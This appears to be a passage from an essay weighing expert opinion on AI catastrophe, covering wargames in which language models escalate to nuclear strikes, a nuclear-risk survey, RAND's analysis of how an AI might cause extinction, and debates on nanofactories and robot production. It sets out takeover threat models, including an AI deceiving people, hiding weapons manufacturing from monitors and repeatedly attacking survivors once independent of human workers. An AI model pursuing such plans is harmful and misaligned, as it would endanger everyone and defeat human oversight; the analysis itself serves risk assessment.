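RAND's participants also considered an AI that advised leaders but had no connection to the missiles. Geist and Lohn thought this achievable by 2040, at least for some decisions, and thought it could reduce human error if it worked. But Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, warn that leaders may come to rely on such advice and follow it with so little thought that the AI is effectively in charge. The quality of the advice is a machine learning question, though strategists have to help define good advice. How far a leader would follow it is a question for psychologists and political scientists.

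Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. In each simulation, one model played all eight countries, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. All five models escalated at the start, even in a scenario with no initial attack. Nuclear strikes made up about 7% of actions for a version of GPT-4 without safety training, and its explanation for one attack included the words "We have it! Let's use it." Among the four models with safety training, GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched a nuclear weapon, and nuclear strikes made up about 0.2% of actions or less for the other two.

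The difference between the two versions of GPT-4 is good evidence that training affects how readily a model escalates. It is weaker evidence of how a country would behave, and Rivera and colleagues call their study a proof of concept. They had no humans play the same game, so they couldn't show that people would have done better.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared the decisions of national security experts with those of language models. The 214 experts, in 48 teams, responded to a fictional crisis between American and Chinese ships near the Taiwan Strait. After the teams' first decisions, a new AI weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The researchers then had three OpenAI models simulate teams in the same crisis. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 did so for ten actions and GPT-4o for nine.

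In the first round, the models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless attacked. But when a team began with mostly peaceful choices, GPT-4o turned aggressive in the second round 86% of the time, compared with 65% for the experts. The simulated advisers rarely disagreed, and describing all of them as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to their choices, though it presumably would with a real president's advisers.

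Payne had three more recent models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Newer models have since replaced them. Each turn, both sides declared what they would do and then secretly chose an action, which could be different. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of a strategic nuclear strike. *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, King's College London's announcement of the study, gives the 95% as the share of scenarios with nuclear threats, which understates the result.

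All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but a model chose it only once. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, and a rule for simulating accidents turned it into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. Payne told Axios that the models were "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026).

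The rules probably encouraged this. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game. Winning did not depend on the number of people killed. Making concessions to an attacker would have been bad play, so a model's refusal to make them in the game is weak evidence that it would refuse when advising a real government.

Payne's results on deadlines are more useful. GPT-5.2 used battlefield nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. The scenarios differed in other ways, so the deadline may not fully explain the gap. Still, a developer who had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have concluded that it was cautious. AI specialists can run such tests, but they would need strategists to tell them which pressures a leader is likely to face.

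### From models to governments

Many strategists object to drawing conclusions about real wars from these games. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, call it a "category error" to treat a contest between models as a wargame, because wargames are meant to show how people reason under pressure. They say results like Payne's are evidence about language models, while people still control nuclear weapons. Payne partly agrees, since he wants researchers to check how closely models match human reasoning before using them to study crises.

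Panda and Reddie also suggest why models escalate. The classic books on nuclear strategy cover threats and resolve at length but backing down only briefly. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence requires it, and voice their doubts in private, where no model can learn from them. This explanation is plausible, and a machine learning researcher might not have thought of it. But it is also a claim about how training affects models, a subject on which Panda and Reddie are less reliable. They credit Payne with the hypothesis that training on human feedback makes models escalate, when he mainly suggests that it made GPT-5.2 more restrained until the model faced a deadline.

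Some strategists think AI models are useful as opponents in war games. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a game about the defence of the Arctic in which people from NATO countries played against an AI-run Russian team. The institute concluded that AI can play an effective adversary over a whole game and put real pressure on human decision-makers. That makes it useful for training, but a challenging opponent may not behave as Russia would.

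The simulations matter most for the risk of war if leaders follow a model's advice, but none of these three studies had a human leader decide whether to do so.

### The 2024 survey of nuclear experts

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of nuclear specialists, with 110 experts and 41 superforecasters. It was conducted for the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network, which works to reduce nuclear risk. The experts had at least five years of relevant experience, or two years and a graduate degree. The median participant spent nine hours on two surveys. The main question was whether nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045.

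| Question | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people by 2045 | 5% | 1% |
| A country deliberately detonates a nuclear weapon, other than in a test, by 2030 | 1% | 0.5% |
| A country launches by 2030 because it wrongly believes it is under attack | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| A nuclear weapon explodes by accident by 2030 | 1% | 0.05% |
| Reduction in the main risk if major powers limit AI in nuclear command | 20% | 7% |
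| Chance that they adopt such limits | 20% | 9% |

The death toll in the main question is about one-eightieth of the toll that defines an AI catastrophe here. Whether a nuclear war could kill everyone is a separate matter.

Williams and colleagues asked about six general policies, including the limits on AI. Under these limits, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council would jointly work out how to assess the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, and suspend the most dangerous uses. None of the participants whose answers the researchers analysed thought this would increase the risk of nuclear war. The median expert expected the limits to reduce the risk by as much as having governments search their own systems for ways a launch could happen by mistake. The expected reduction from a secure communications network for leaders was slightly larger, at 25%.

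Experts may attribute more or less than a fifth of the risk to AI. The limits wouldn't bind India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea, and would leave less dangerous uses of AI in place, so AI's share could be larger. It could also be smaller, because working on the limits together might improve relations between the major powers, and that part of the benefit would have nothing to do with AI. In absolute terms, the median reduction the researchers calculated was half a percentage point among experts and 0.04 points among superforecasters.

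Participants attached more importance to ordinary political conflict. The median participant gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and would more than double their estimate of the risk of nuclear disaster if it did. Fighting between Russia and the United States would roughly triple the estimate. By contrast, the median participant wouldn't change it if missile submarines became easier to detect, which is surprising given how much deterrence theory depends on hidden forces. Many participants did think detection would matter, but they disagreed about whether it would raise or lower the risk.

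### The gap appears here too

The experts' 5% is five times the superforecasters' 1%. The XPT found a gap in the same direction for nuclear war, so the roughly eightfold gap on AI extinction can't be due only to something specific to AI specialists, such as their ties to effective altruism. Nuclear experts, like AI safety researchers, may have chosen their field because they were already worried, or superforecasters may give too much weight to the many years without a disaster.

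More knowledge doesn't explain the gap either. Williams and colleagues also asked 401 members of the public, whose median was 10%, twice the experts'. The experts and superforecasters gave similar answers on four disputed questions, including how robust deterrence is and whether a nuclear strike would lead to retaliation. None of the differences was statistically significant, though with only 41 superforecasters the survey could have missed a real one. The two groups may hold similar views about nuclear strategy but derive very different probabilities from them.

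No one can yet tell which group is closer to the truth. In 2005, 79 security specialists gave a median 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack occurred, but this doesn't show that they were wrong, because their median estimate implied an 80% chance of that outcome.

Skilled forecasters can also disagree enormously. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that in March 2022, just after Russia invaded Ukraine, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear strike on London in the following month. The highest estimate was 0.02%, about four million times the lowest. They disagreed this much even though the question concerned a familiar weapon, a named city and a single month, and didn't require them to guess what AI would be able to do.

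## Whether biological, nuclear or climatic means could kill everyone

A war or an epidemic could kill billions and still leave humanity far from extinction. The world has more than eight billion people, so a disaster that killed 99.99% of them would leave over 800,000 alive. To leave fewer than 5,000, a disaster would have to kill all but about one person in 1.6 million.

The last survivors would probably be much harder to kill than the first victims. They would be people on remote islands or in deserts, or people whose immune systems resisted a disease that killed almost everyone else. Even the deadliest disease would leave eight million survivors if one person in a thousand never came into contact with it.

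Each survivor would also have more food. Suppose the world's stored food could feed everyone for three months. If 99% of people died, the same food could feed the rest for 25 years, provided they could get to it and it didn't spoil. The population might then recover. Growing at 1% a year, a population of 5,000 would reach eight billion in about 1,400 years.

Training in machine learning doesn't cover whether biological, nuclear or climatic means could kill everyone. In *Extinction of the human species* (2025), ÓhÉigeartaigh reviews the research on what could do so and calls extinction "a very high bar", even for several threats combined. For extinction to occur, any survivors would have to be unable to feed themselves or have children, and humanity would have to fail to understand the threat and respond in time.

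### The RAND study

In May 2025, RAND published the study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who led it, describes the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician to determine how an AI might try to kill everyone with nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would want to.

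They tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. This sets a high standard of proof for the danger, because a scenario that only might cause extinction does not refute the hypothesis.

The team was most confident about nuclear weapons, finding "no plausible way" for AI to cause extinction with them. Vermeer writes that even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, they could not hit everyone directly, and there are too few to contaminate all farmland. Even if the AI aimed at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

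The team was less sure about pathogens. Vermeer thinks a combination of them could probably come close to killing everyone who caught them, but communities would isolate themselves once they saw what was happening, and the AI would have to reach them some other way. The study is more cautious than Vermeer's article. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team could not determine whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk, or rule them out.

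The result for climate change is more surprising. The team concluded that people could survive ordinary global warming, if necessary by moving towards the poles. But industry can make far more powerful greenhouse gases, which stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic the world makes in a year, would leave nowhere on earth habitable. The team calls this "a true extinction threat" that may refute its own hypothesis, but says it is unclear how an AI would bring it about. The AI would have to organise a huge amount of manufacturing without international monitors noticing. How long anyone could hide such a programme is a question for chemical engineers and atmospheric scientists.

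For any of the three routes, according to the study, an AI would need four things:

1. the aim of causing human extinction
2. control of key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and don't notice what it is doing
4. the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

The first requirement seems too strict. Vermeer argues that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, and the study adds that heating the planet on that scale would require hiding the work from people. But an AI could hide its work while pursuing another goal, like the oxygen-removing AI that one of the XPT's teams imagined. ÓhÉigeartaigh likewise describes an AI that makes large-scale changes to the environment because it is indifferent to human survival. Neither AI would need to want everyone dead, only to pursue its goal even if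 that killed everyone.

The study mostly considers the three methods separately, but it says that a capable attacker might well combine them. Each method would then need to kill fewer people, because another could be used against the survivors. A small remaining population would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

RAND's study also covers only known dangers. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks that technologies not yet developed may well pose the greatest direct risk of extinction, and no profession specialises in those. RAND's results are therefore more useful for judging how hard it would be to cause extinction with existing means than for estimating the limits of what a much more capable AI could do. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that only the question about more capable AI matters.

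Vermeer opposes halting AI development over such an uncertain risk, and recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and watching more closely for pandemics. These measures would also make it harder for people to cause the same disasters, so their value doesn't depend on settling the argument about alignment.

### Nuclear winter and its critics

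Hunger might cause most of the deaths in a large nuclear war. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where rain could not wash it out. The soot could stay there for years, blocking sunlight, cooling the earth and ruining harvests even in countries that took no part in the war. One research team that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites estimated that more than two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between Russia and the United States. Another team expected the fires to send up much less soot, with milder effects.

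Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, writes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally predicted severe cooling from a nuclear war, while scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons have disputed it. Edward Teller, a physicist at one of those laboratories, argued in the 1980s that too much was uncertain to know whether a war would cool the climate, though he did not directly deny that it could. Ross sides with the civilian scientists and suspects that the laboratories' interest in nuclear weapons affects their judgment. As with AI safety researchers, an estimate of the cooling may depend partly on which experts one asks.

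The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent review requested by the US Congress, did not settle the dispute. The committee found that uncertainty builds up at every step, from the choice of targets to the fires, the smoke, the climate and the harvest. It did no modelling of its own, and radioactive fallout was outside its remit. A United Nations panel is due to report on the same subject in 2027.

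The dispute matters less for extinction, because if five billion people died, three billion would still be alive. Ross cites research suggesting that a war between Russia and the United States could cool the earth as much as the coldest part of the last ice age, which people survived. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because people in the ice age didn't depend on harvests, and the cooling after a war would come too suddenly for societies to adapt. But ÓhÉigeartaigh also concludes that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it would leave humanity much less able to deal with anything else.

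However, the specialists' idea of a realistic war may not suit an AI attacker. The National Academies criticised older studies for assuming tens of thousands of powerful warheads, more than now exist, and that countries would use all of them, when about half is more likely. Its own largest scenario has 2,000 warheads. These corrections are sensible for a war between governments, but an AI trying to kill everyone would have no reason to hold back half the weapons or to choose targets by military doctrine. RAND's assumption that it would launch everything is more appropriate, and an AI specialist could fairly point this out to a climate scientist.

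### What biologists think

Past epidemics have killed large shares of populations without coming close to causing human extinction. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. Diseases that European colonists brought to the Americas killed about 90% of the indigenous people there, according to one estimate. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work that describes how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction. Such a pandemic would have to reach nearly everyone and kill or sterilise nearly everyone it reached.

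Estimates for engineered pathogens vary more. Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who studied the question in 2017, called the chance that one would be the main cause of extinction "extremely low", but did not rule it out. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose figures *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) reproduces, puts the risk over the next century at 1 in 30, compared with about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. Ord's overall figures cover existential catastrophe, not just extinction, and critics have called his pandemic estimate too high. Ord is also not a biologist, so his lack of relevant training weakens one of the best-known pandemic estimates, just as it would weaken an AI specialist's estimate for this link.

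Biologists have also become more worried about mirror bacteria after studying them. These hypothetical organisms would be built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, warn that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might offer little protection against them, and that natural predators might not keep their numbers down. The researchers "cannot rule out" lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They think the ability to make such bacteria is at least a decade away, and they want to prevent anyone from making them.

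Most of the 38 authors were sceptical at first. Some had hoped to create mirror life themselves, including recipients of a $3 million grant that the US National Science Foundation awarded for that purpose in 2019, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. One of them, Kate Adamala, told Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that the practical uses that had attracted them to the field "are the reasons we’re terrified of it now". Two of the authors wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at making mirror bacteria had stopped.

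These scientists changed their minds against their own interests, and they did not choose their field because they already feared it. Their concern is therefore more persuasive than the same concern from people who had always been worried.

The warning gives no probability of extinction, but if it is correct, it weakens the usual argument that isolated people would survive. RAND doubted that pathogens could kill everyone mainly because such people would be hard to reach. An organism that spread through the wild could reach them even if they avoided all contact with others, and it might also attack the plants they ate.

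The case also shows that a low estimate may mean little if nobody has studied the danger. According to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, chemists briefly raised the risk in 1992, but the Stanford microbiologist David Relman says that synthetic biologists did not seriously consider it because the technology seemed remote. A survey of biologists in 2015 would probably have found little concern. Thorough analysis came only when synthetic biologists worked with immunologists, ecologists and plant scientists. A machine learning researcher could have contributed little to that analysis, but might now help judge whether AI could make the technology arrive sooner.

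### An attacker that doesn't stop

Much of the reassuring evidence comes from disasters that nobody directed at the survivors. For example, ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate, based on how long the human genus has survived, that the risk of extinction from natural causes is less than 1 in 870,000 a year. Unlike a natural disaster, an AI might seek out survivors, so specialists who are used to studying single disasters could underestimate the danger.

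If an AI attacked repeatedly and killed 90% of the remaining people each time, about the share that epidemics killed in the Americas, seven attacks would reduce eight billion people to about 800. No single attack would have to come close to killing everyone. In practice the share killed would probably fall each time, because the survivors would be the best hidden or the most resistant. But the AI could also learn from each attempt, and it would have plenty of time, since a population that needed 1,400 years to recover would be vulnerable for most of that time.

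An AI that had already taken control would need even less, because it could keep people from farming or from leaving a region and wait for them to die. Historians of genocide may know more about this than epidemiologists do, though in all the cases they study, the killers were human and depended on other humans for food and supplies.

An AI would depend on people too, at least at first. The RAND team expected the infrastructure that AI runs on to "almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died. The AI's first attack could therefore be its last, because it would have killed the people who ran its power stations. To attack seven times, it would need machines that could do their work.

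The specialists' doubts are therefore most convincing about an AI that attacks while it still needs people, since it would have to kill everyone more or less at once. They are much less convincing about an AI that waits until it can supply its own power and do its own repairs, even if its weapons are no better.

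## Nanotechnology, robots and the physical side of a takeover

To outlast humanity, an AI would need a constant supply of electricity, repairs within days or weeks, and eventually new chips, all without human workers. An AI with no interest in surviving could ignore these needs, but in most accounts of a takeover the AI has a goal and must keep operating to pursue it.

Some of these needs are more urgent than others. An AI couldn't put off repairing power lines, but it might go years without making new chips. If 10% of its chips failed each year, it would still have about 35% of them after ten years, and it could add the ones people had left behind. The delay would help the AI a lot, because chip factories depend on a great many specialised suppliers.

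Writers on AI risk have proposed two ways an AI could do without people. It could invent molecular machines that build almost anything from simple chemicals, or it could wait until ordinary robots can do the work. Chemists are best placed to judge the first, and roboticists, manufacturing engineers and economists the second. AI specialists mostly make claims about how long either would take, which is a separate question from whether it is possible.

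### From Drexler to "diamondoid bacteria"

Much of the discussion of molecular machines goes back to the engineer K. Eric Drexler. In *Nanosystems* (1992), based on his doctoral thesis, he described a desktop factory in which microscopic conveyors and arms would join molecules into small parts, and small parts into larger ones, until the product was big enough to use. The factory could also build another factory. If each took a day to copy itself, one would become about a thousand in ten days and about a million in twenty.

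Chemists normally mix their ingredients in a liquid or gas and let the molecules bump into each other at random. Drexler's factory would instead rely on mechanosynthesis, in which a tiny tool carries a reactive molecule to an exact spot and presses it into place to make it react. Letting go is hard because, at that scale, the tool holds the molecule with a chemical bond. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, titotal (2023) compares this to laying bricks by gluing your hand to each brick, gluing the brick to the wall, and then ripping your hand away.

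In Yudkowsky's 2022 scenario, an AI uses biological molecules to build a first generation of machines, which make tougher ones that he calls diamondoid bacteria. These would copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air, spread around the world on the jet stream, hide in people's blood and all strike at the same time. As far as titotal could find, Yudkowsky coined the phrase on Twitter in 2021 and no scientific paper uses it. Chemists do use the word "diamondoid", mostly for a family of strong, cage-shaped hydrocarbons.

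Such machines might solve the AI's supply problem as well as kill people, since anything that could copy itself from air and sunlight might also build solar panels and chips. Drexler's factory would be less independent, because it would need electricity, cooling, and natural gas or a similar raw material, according to Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?*. Something would still have to run the gas supply and the power station.

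### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Drexler's best-known scientific critic was Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the discovery of fullerenes, hollow molecules of carbon. Smalley argued in 2001 that an assembler would need several fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction. The fingers, also made of atoms, would be too fat to fit into the space, and the atoms they carried would stick to them. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presents four letters in which the two men argued about this.

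Drexler answered that his machines had no such fingers. They would bring whole reactive molecules together, as enzymes and ribosomes do in living cells. Smalley agreed that enzymes do precise chemistry, but said that they work only in water, and that biology can't make steel, aluminium or silicon crystals. If Drexler's machines worked like enzymes, they would be limited to roughly what living things can make. If they worked without water, Smalley wanted to know what new chemistry they would use.

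Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. He said machinery would hold the molecules in exactly the right positions, which would also prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley answered that pushing two molecules together would certainly make them react, but usually not in the way anyone wanted, and that the reactions that worked reliably would make "a very, very short list".

Neither Drexler nor Smalley could point to an experiment that settled their dispute. Drexler had calculations, and Smalley had a chemist's experience of reactions going wrong, though mostly reactions of a different kind. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* points out that Smalley's objections apply to mechanosynthesis, not to self-replicating machines in general, which might work in some other way.

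Drexler had called for an independent scientific review, and in 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council published one. The committee found that people could calculate what such systems might do in theory, but could not reliably predict how fast or accurately they would work in practice, or which reactions they could perform. It recommended funding experiments that would connect the theory to real devices.

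### Ten months on diamond

Few such experiments followed. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group that formed in the early 2000s to build Drexler's kind of factory, hoped to assemble complex structures in large numbers by 2023 and have nanofactories on sale by 2030. titotal, a physicist who simulates materials at this scale, found that all the group's publications appeared to be theoretical.

One of them simulated a tool placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. With a germanium tip, the placement failed four times out of five, and with a silicon tip it failed every time. A later paper used a more advanced simulation and reported that the germanium tip always worked, which titotal found hard to believe. The simulations also showed that two tools would fuse if their tips met, so running many of them side by side would be difficult.

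Only one experimental team joined the project, under the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. After ten months it had only a few poor images of a diamond surface, and without good images nobody can tell whether an atom has landed in the right place. The microscope's tip also kept losing its shape on the diamond, and each time the researchers had to move it to a piece of metal, restore it there and move it back. They abandoned diamond for silicon, on which they managed to operate a mechanical switch.

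Researchers have had more success with other approaches, building a molecular arm that picks up a cargo molecule and sets it down elsewhere, and a DNA robot that targeted tumours in mice. But Moriarty told titotal that in the 33 years since IBM used a microscope to write its initials in xenon atoms, nobody had used that kind of microscope to assemble even a simple three-dimensional structure. titotal guessed that nanofactories, which Yudkowsky in 1999 had expected by 2010, were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all.

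When titotal made that guess, AI was mostly useful for writing code and filling in applications. It is now much better at theory, but a lack of theory wasn't what stopped the Nottingham team. Moriarty has suggested that machine learning could automate the preparation of microscope tips, which might have saved his team a lot of time but wouldn't have added to Smalley's list of workable reactions.

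### Possible, but how soon?

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, replied that titotal had missed the main point of disagreement. He accepted that ordinary human science probably wouldn't produce these machines in our lifetimes, but he wanted to know whether a million superintelligences could do it in a few years.

The two were fairly close on whether such machines are possible. Kokotajlo gave a 95% chance that some material would allow a general-purpose nanofactory far more impressive than ordinary life. titotal gave a more than 95% chance that some self-copying machine could improve on bacteria, but had no idea by how much. They disagreed more about diamondoid, which Kokotajlo thought about 80% likely to work and titotal at most 10%.

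titotal and Kokotajlo disagreed much more about speed. titotal expected experiments to be the bottleneck, because an AI that employed people in a laboratory would have to work at their pace, and a fully automated laboratory would probably take people more than a few years to build. Kokotajlo thought superintelligences with an obedient nation's help might build one in less than a year, or perhaps a couple of years. He put the chance of some very powerful kind of nanofactory at around 50%, but admitted that he had no real basis for the number and suspected that titotal had none either.

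An AI specialist may be able to say how many copies of an AI would be available for this work. People who build and run laboratories know more about how long an automated one would take. Nobody knows how many experiments the AI would need, because chemists haven't got far enough to discover most of the obstacles.

Even if titotal is right, an AI could use other weapons. In comments on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, another posting of the review, titotal says the review investigates "one specific method" and does not refute AI risk in general.

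### What bacteria prove

Defenders of nanotechnology cite bacteria as proof that self-copying molecular machines are possible. Bacteria copy themselves from cheap ingredients, and they evolved without a designer who understood chemistry. Defenders add that living cells are made of fairly weak materials, so a designer who used stronger ones should be able to do better.

Bacteria are self-copying machines that do precise chemistry in water, and Smalley never denied that such machines are possible. He asked whether anything could do chemistry that precise without water and make the materials that modern industry needs. Biology therefore makes a self-copying weapon plausible, such as the mirror bacteria that some biologists fear, but it doesn't show that an AI could have a self-copying chip factory.

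Doubling times in biology can also mislead, because they hold only while there is enough food. The descendants of a bacterium that divides every 20 minutes would outweigh the earth in less than two days if they didn't run out of food. A commenter on *The industrial explosion* proposes that an AI could breed biological robots, which wouldn't depend on a worldwide supply chain, and notes that fruit flies can double their mass every one to three days. But the flies need something else to grow their food, so the speed of farming would soon limit a large population.

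People can expect very fast industrial growth without expecting nanotechnology to start it. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss three phases: AI first directs human workers, then machines that can reproduce themselves take over the work, and finally manufacturing becomes precise to the atom. On this view, robots alone could make an AI independent of people.

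### Robots in 2026

The world has plenty of robots, but few could replace a repair crew. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) counted five million industrial robots at work in 2025, up 9% in a year. At that rate, the total would double in about eight years. Most of these robots are arms that stay in one place and do a narrow job. About two million are in China, according to the IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026).

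Humanoid robots could more easily take over jobs in buildings designed for people, and manufacturers are rapidly making more of them, though nobody is sure how many. The table shows five counts for the first half of 2026, from ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026), Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) and 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026).

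| Who counted | Whose robots | Shipped, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | All makers | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | All makers | Over 22,000 |
| IDC | All makers | Nearly 25,000 |
| A Chinese industry alliance | Chinese makers only | Over 30,000 |
| A Chinese national industry group | Chinese makers only | Over 40,000 |

The group behind the highest figure didn't disclose how it counted, but even IDC's lower figure is more than five times what it was a year earlier. The Chinese company Unitree had built about 18,000 humanoid robots in total by August, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026).

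Although these robots are numerous, the work they do falls far short of keeping a power station running without people. AgiBot, the largest maker by IDC's count, has more than 300 robots performing and giving tours at a Chinese theme park, and another 100 guiding shoppers in ASDA stores. Its robots also inspect tablets on a factory line, and UBTECH's humanoids sort and assemble parts on trial lines.

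Forecasters disagree about how soon that will change. In Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, one professional forecaster calls humanoids experimental because they are slow, expensive and clumsy, while another thinks several companies will almost inevitably sell competent warehouse robots before 2030. On another Metaculus question, 112 forecasters gave a 74% chance that a robot able to learn new tasks from video would be on sale for under $20,000 before 2030, though that ability is far short of what a robot would need to repair a transformer that no video covers.

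The LEAP panel's median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI) is of limited use here, because the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI only in terms of non-physical work. Whether robots would soon follow is disputed. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot. Binder points out that people already perform surgery and build underwater structures by remote control, so the machines are good enough when they have a competent operator.

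Roboticists have reasons to expect a longer delay. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) says that the pace of progress depends on good training data and on combining AI models with simulation and an understanding of the physical world. It also says that robots need an immense amount of data to do each new task safely. An AI that had killed everyone would have less reason to care about safety, but it would still need reliable robots, because a wrong repair could disable a power station.

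### Gears, factories and workers

Even with perfect software, someone would still have to build the robots. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) assume that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work, that money is no obstacle, and that human engineers are still in charge. They estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and that output had been doubling every six months. They don't trust that trend, because it starts from a very small number and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing.

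The scarcest part would be the reducer, a set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak spin into a slow, strong movement. A fairly simple humanoid needs six reducers of one type. The world makes about three million of those a year, enough for 500,000 robots if every one went into a humanoid. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers each robot needs.

Factories also take time to build. Tesla's plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, but a similar project in the West usually takes two years or more. Making ten million humanoid robots a year would need about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 people to build them and at least as many to run them.

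If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider five to ten million plausible, and think more than 15 million would take unusual luck. They cite American fighter plane production in the Second World War, which went from growing by a quarter each year to nearly tripling annually. But the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, even with wartime urgency and vast public funds.

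Manufacturing engineers can correct AI specialists, and often economists, on these questions. But Denain and Rivière mostly leave out robots that build other robots, which are why some people expect much faster growth.

### An economy that copies itself

Binder uses input-output tables to estimate how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work. These tables record what each industry buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s, and in 1945 used them to forecast American steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. Using American tables for 402 industries, Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year without any new technology.

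Growth is slower today because new factories are useless without workers, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce. If factories could also make the workers, nearly all output could go into building more factories. Even if people consumed half of it, the economy would grow by about 50% a year, doubling every 20 months.

This calculation describes an economy that is already automated. Getting there would take longer, and Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double at first. He expects robot production to reach tens of millions within a few years, which Denain and Rivière think is unlikely, though not impossible, by the end of 2030.

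His claim that robots would be cheap depends heavily on how capable they are. He calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced a worker who costs $30 an hour. This calculation assumes the robot does as much in an hour as the worker and leaves out the cost of repairs, electricity and computing. A robot that worked a quarter as fast would take about six months to pay for itself, which would still make it an excellent investment.

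History offers some support for a sudden change. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson writes that the human economy doubled every 250,000 years under foraging, about every 1,000 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. A drop in the doubling time from 15 years to one would be a smaller jump than either of the earlier ones. But two jumps are a very small sample, and neither shows that automation will cause a third.

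Binder warns against asking the wrong experts. Admiral William Leahy told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off, claiming to speak "as an expert in explosives", when the question was one for nuclear physicists. The warning applies equally to AI specialists. Economists can check Binder's tables, but roboticists have to judge whether machines could do every job in them, and engineers have to judge whether the construction times are realistic.

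### Ten doublings

Suppose the world has 100,000 humanoid robots at the end of 2026, which is about what the highest counts suggest, and that an AI would need 100 million (a number chosen only for illustration) to run its own industry. The number of robots would have to grow a thousandfold, which is about ten doublings.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Time to reach 100 million |
|---|---|---|
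| 8 years | Recent output of robotic arms | 80 years |
| 1 year | Binder's automated economy | 10 years |
| 6 months | Recent output of humanoids | 5 years |
| 1 week | A rate that Davidson and MacAskill discuss | 10 weeks |

The people in the table could all agree that robots can build robots and still give answers on timing that range from weeks to a lifetime. Hubinger's estimate covers the next ten years. Even if rapid growth began immediately, an AI whose robots doubled in number every year would only just have its 100 million robots by the end of that period.

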